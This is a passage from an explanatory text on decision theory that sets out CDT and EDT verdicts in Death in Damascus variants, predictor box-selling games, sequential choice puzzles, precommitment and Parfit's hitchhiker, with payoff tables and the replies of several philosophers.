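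Yet she can foresee that all agents who choose a city themselves will die, while half of those who buy the coin will live. She can't blame her circumstances either, because if she goes to Aleppo and finds Death there, the coin would have given her an even chance of being somewhere else.

Schwarz answers Ahmed in a blog post that borrows the title of Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*. He points out that if deliberation leaves an agent undecided, something other than reasoning must break the tie, and the result depends on whether Death can predict it. With survival worth $1,000 and a $1 fee, the two theories seem to do as follows on average:

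| What Death can predict | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

The CDT agent does better in the first two rows because her indecision randomizes her choice for free, as a coin would. Ahmed's example is the third row. Schwarz denies that a CDT agent should remain undecided in that case, because Death is certain to meet her if she does, and any definite act looks better than that. But no definite act is stable either. Once she is sure she will buy the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to one of them would save her $1.

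He concludes that CDT may recommend nothing in this case, or may need a further rule for choosing among unstable options. He notes that buying the coin comes out best if we rank these options by how well someone who had settled on each could expect to do. Ranking them this way helps the agent, but an EDT agent ranks her options in much the same way, and a causal decision theorist would have to explain why the method is legitimate here but not elsewhere.

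Schwarz also questions whether buying the coin is obviously rational. Suppose you had to give up both your arms to get it. If you were confident that you would do so, you would think that going straight to Aleppo gave you the same even chance of survival and let you keep your arms. The example makes it easier to believe that no option is rational, but an agent who goes straight to Aleppo for this reason will still die.

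Others defend CDT's verdict more directly. Solomon thinks the agent should be indifferent to a free coin that Death cannot foresee her using. If Death is waiting where she would otherwise have gone, the coin lowers her chance of dying from 1 to one half, but if he is in the other city, it raises the chance from 0 to one half. This argument is good while she thinks the two cases equally likely, but once she has settled on a city, she should be almost certain that Death is there. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts CDT's advice and doubts that the intuition in favor of the coin holds up once we ask how Death can predict everything about her except the toss.

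Deliberation itself can also be dangerous. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts with only 60 percent accuracy, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up undecided. It seems the agent should just pick a city, although she will regret whichever she picks.

Levinstein and Soares think their "Death on Olympus" problem is a more general counterexample, because it doesn't depend on how a CDT agent deliberates. The agent can go to either city for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods:

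| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, so every standard version of CDT recommends against climbing it. A CDT agent therefore dies in a city with $0, while EDT and FDT agents climb and get $500. But the opportunity defence works here. Death was waiting for her in a city, so if she had climbed, she would have survived with −$1, which is worse than the $0 she got. The coin is more damaging to CDT because it would have helped her wherever Death was waiting.

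### Buying a box that is probably empty

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a game in which declining to play is free. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. His predictions are 75 percent accurate, and she knows this. Her possible gains and losses are:

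| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buys box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At most one box is empty, so she must think that at least one has a 50 percent or better chance of being full. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her and costs $1, so its causal score is at least 50 cents, and CDT recommends buying it. But any box she buys has only a 25 percent chance of being full, which makes it worth 75 cents, so she loses 25 cents on average. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the purchase was bad. EDT and FDT agents lose nothing because they don't buy a box.

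In three purchases out of four, declining would have saved her $1, and in the fourth it would have cost her $2. So in the circumstances she actually faces, declining would have left her 25 cents better off on average. A causal decision theorist can fairly criticize people who decline, since they usually face two full boxes and pass up $2. But this doesn't excuse the buyer, who could have kept her money whatever the seller had predicted.

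The game also differs from Newcomb's problem in giving someone a reason to set it up, since the seller profits from a CDT agent. Nobody profits from offering her Newcomb's boxes, because she would not pay more than $1,000 to play if she expected the opaque box to be empty. Even if the seller is right only 55 percent of the time about which box she will buy, he can profit by replacing the $3 with any prize between $2 and about $2.22. People are often at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and had won 61 percent more often than it had lost. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict its purchases perfectly.

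Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the buyer in this argument acts on the credences she had before deliberating. On his version of CDT, an act must have the highest score when she chooses it. Buying box 1 fails because once she is about to buy it, she expects it to be empty. Declining fails too, because once she is about to decline, she expects both boxes to be full. He thinks she should remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how she will break the tie, she finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average, which is more than an EDT agent gains.

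If the seller can foresee the tie-break, no option is stable, as in the third row of the table about Death. Schwarz sees no appeal in buying and finds declining intuitively better, but he could also accept that nothing is permitted or forbidden. That defence stops CDT from recommending the purchase, but it doesn't explain why the buyer should keep her money.

She could also use a real coin, but the seller can discourage this. Suppose he can see whether she tosses one and empties both boxes if she does. Tossing a coin would then cause her to lose money, so CDT recommends against it, and she is back in the original game.

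Another defence appeals to caution. Solomon uses it to answer a similar problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an envelope holds $40 and two boxes hold $100 between them. A predictor puts all $100 in one box if he expects the agent to take the other, and splits it evenly if he expects her to take the envelope. At least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so standard CDT never recommends the envelope. Solomon borrows a theory by Lara Buchak in which a risk-averse agent gives less weight to her chance of getting more than the worst result. For example, she might square the chance, so that one half counts as a quarter. If she is 50 percent confident that the predictor expected the envelope, and 25 percent confident for each box, each box is worth $31.25 to her, so she prefers the $40 envelope.

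The same squaring can make the buyer decline the seller's offer. If she thinks each box is 50 percent likely to be full, buying scores −1 + 3 × 0.5², a loss of 25 cents. But if she became sure that she would decline, she would think each box at least 75 percent likely to be full. Buying would then score at least −1 + 3 × 0.75², a gain of about 69 cents. Risk aversion therefore makes buying less attractive, but it doesn't give her a reason to decline that she would still have once she was sure she would decline.

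Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she might instead consider several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. She would then decline the offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This works only if, for each box, she keeps considering a set of probabilities on which that box is probably empty, even when she is sure she will buy neither.

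### Foreseeing a bad choice

The loss becomes certain if the buyer has an earlier decision to make. The seller fills the boxes on Sunday and will offer them on Tuesday. On Monday, he says he will cancel the offer if she pays him 20 cents. Her Monday choice can't affect the boxes, and she can't bind herself to a choice for Tuesday. As Oesterheld and Conitzer understand CDT, she foresees that she will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents. She could have kept all her money by turning down both offers.

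Oesterheld and Conitzer first considered selling a buyer a box and then charging her a small fee to take it back. A buyer who looks ahead can avoid this loss by not buying the box, because she foresees that she will want to return it. Refusing the first step of a foreseen sequence is often a good defence for CDT, but it fails against the Monday offer, which she pays for because she looks ahead.

Paying on Monday is sensible if she would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and an EDT agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too. The mistake is therefore Tuesday's purchase. Schwarz denies that CDT recommends the purchase, so on his view CDT avoids the loss, but he accepts that someone who knew she would foolishly buy a box should pay to prevent it.

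Ahmed has another argument about sequences, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. Her total winnings are:

| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
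|---|---|---|
| One box, bets it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes, she will bet that the prediction was right, because the predictor nearly always is. So she will follow the plan in the first or third row. But the fourth row dominates the first, and the second dominates the third. Ahmed argues that if CDT allows dominated plans, causal decision theorists have no good reason to insist on dominance for single acts.

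Schwarz replies that the agent can't choose a whole plan. At each stage she controls only her present act, and she should treat her later acts like those of another person. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma can't bring about mutual cooperation alone. On his view, the agent's plans and acts may therefore conflict without either being irrational. The conflict is harmless in this example, since one-boxing and betting that the prediction was right nearly always wins $125.

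The conflict is more expensive in a game by Gallow. The agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, exchanging A for B, B for C or C for A. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a bill for $100 in the one before. Suppose she has taken A:

- If she is about to keep it, A is probably empty and B probably holds $100. Swapping would gain her $100 for a $60 fee.
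- If she is about to swap it, A probably holds the bill and B is probably empty. Swapping saves her $100 for a $60 fee.

Either way, swapping is $40 better, so no amount of deliberation will change CDT's recommendation. The CDT agent pays $60 for an empty box, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even. If the predictor is perfect, the CDT agent is certain to lose the $60.

Schwarz thinks this is close to Newcomb's problem. The predictor leaves an EDT agent's first box empty but puts a bill in a CDT agent's first box, so CDT agents face worse circumstances when they decide whether to swap. This is a good defence of the swap, since keeping the box would have cost the CDT agent $100, but it does not defend the two choices together. The three boxes hold the same three amounts for everyone, and she could have broken even by taking B at the start and keeping it. To defend her, a causal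 decision theorist has to say that she is not responsible for the combination, because she never chose it. Some philosophers, such as Brian Hedden, do not think inconsistency over time is a serious fault. But she loses $60 every time she plays, so she may find this hard to accept.

### Binding oneself in advance

These agents would do better if they could commit to their later choices at the start, and CDT often recommends doing so. In the precommitment test, it recommends that an agent bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but not afterward.

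EDT agents also change their minds in this way. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would bind herself to one-boxing before looking, but would take both boxes once she had seen the contents. In each case the agent's attitude changes after an event: the CDT agent loses causal influence over the box, and the EDT agent's choice stops being evidence about it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday in the seller's game. The CDT agent cannot influence the boxes on either day, and her attitude changes only because a future choice has become a present one.

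An agent who could rewrite her own program would follow the same advice. Yudkowsky argued in his 2010 report that a CDT agent would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. But she would have no causal reason to one-box against a predictor who had examined her before the change. So she would make herself one-box against predictors who examine her after the change and keep two-boxing against the rest. CDT can therefore recommend that she abandon it for future predictions without recommending that she adopt LDT in full.

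Oesterheld and Conitzer consider building commitment into CDT, so that an agent follows whatever plan she would have bound herself to at the start. An agent following this "policy-CDT" turns down the Monday offer, but the change doesn't help when the seller makes only the Tuesday offer. It also makes trivial decisions oddly important. Suppose a predictor scans the agent's brain on Friday and offers her Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Policy-CDT would recommend two-boxing if this were her first decision, but if she also has to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, it recommends one-boxing, because her first decision then comes before the scan.

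Derek Parfit described a problem in 1984 that shows why commitment matters outside Newcomb-style box problems. An agent is stranded in the desert without money. A driver offers to take her to town if she will pay him when they arrive, and he can tell from her face whether she will. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her and he wants $1,000. Once she is in town, paying can't cause the rescue, so a CDT agent would keep the money. An EDT agent would keep it too, since she already knows he has rescued her. The driver sees this and leaves either of them in the desert. An LDT agent would pay, so he takes her to town.

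The CDT agent would bind herself to pay if she could do so before the driver read her face. But a disposition can be worth having even if the act it leads to is irrational, as MacAskill held about the disposition to cooperate. Causal decision theorists can therefore still deny that she should pay once she is safe in town.

The opportunity defence applies to the stranded agent as long as she had no way to bind herself to pay. After the driver has gone, nothing she does will bring him back, and she never gets to choose whether to pay. If she could have bound herself and didn't, she failed to follow CDT. But most people can't bind themselves at will, and an LDT agent gets the ride without having to.
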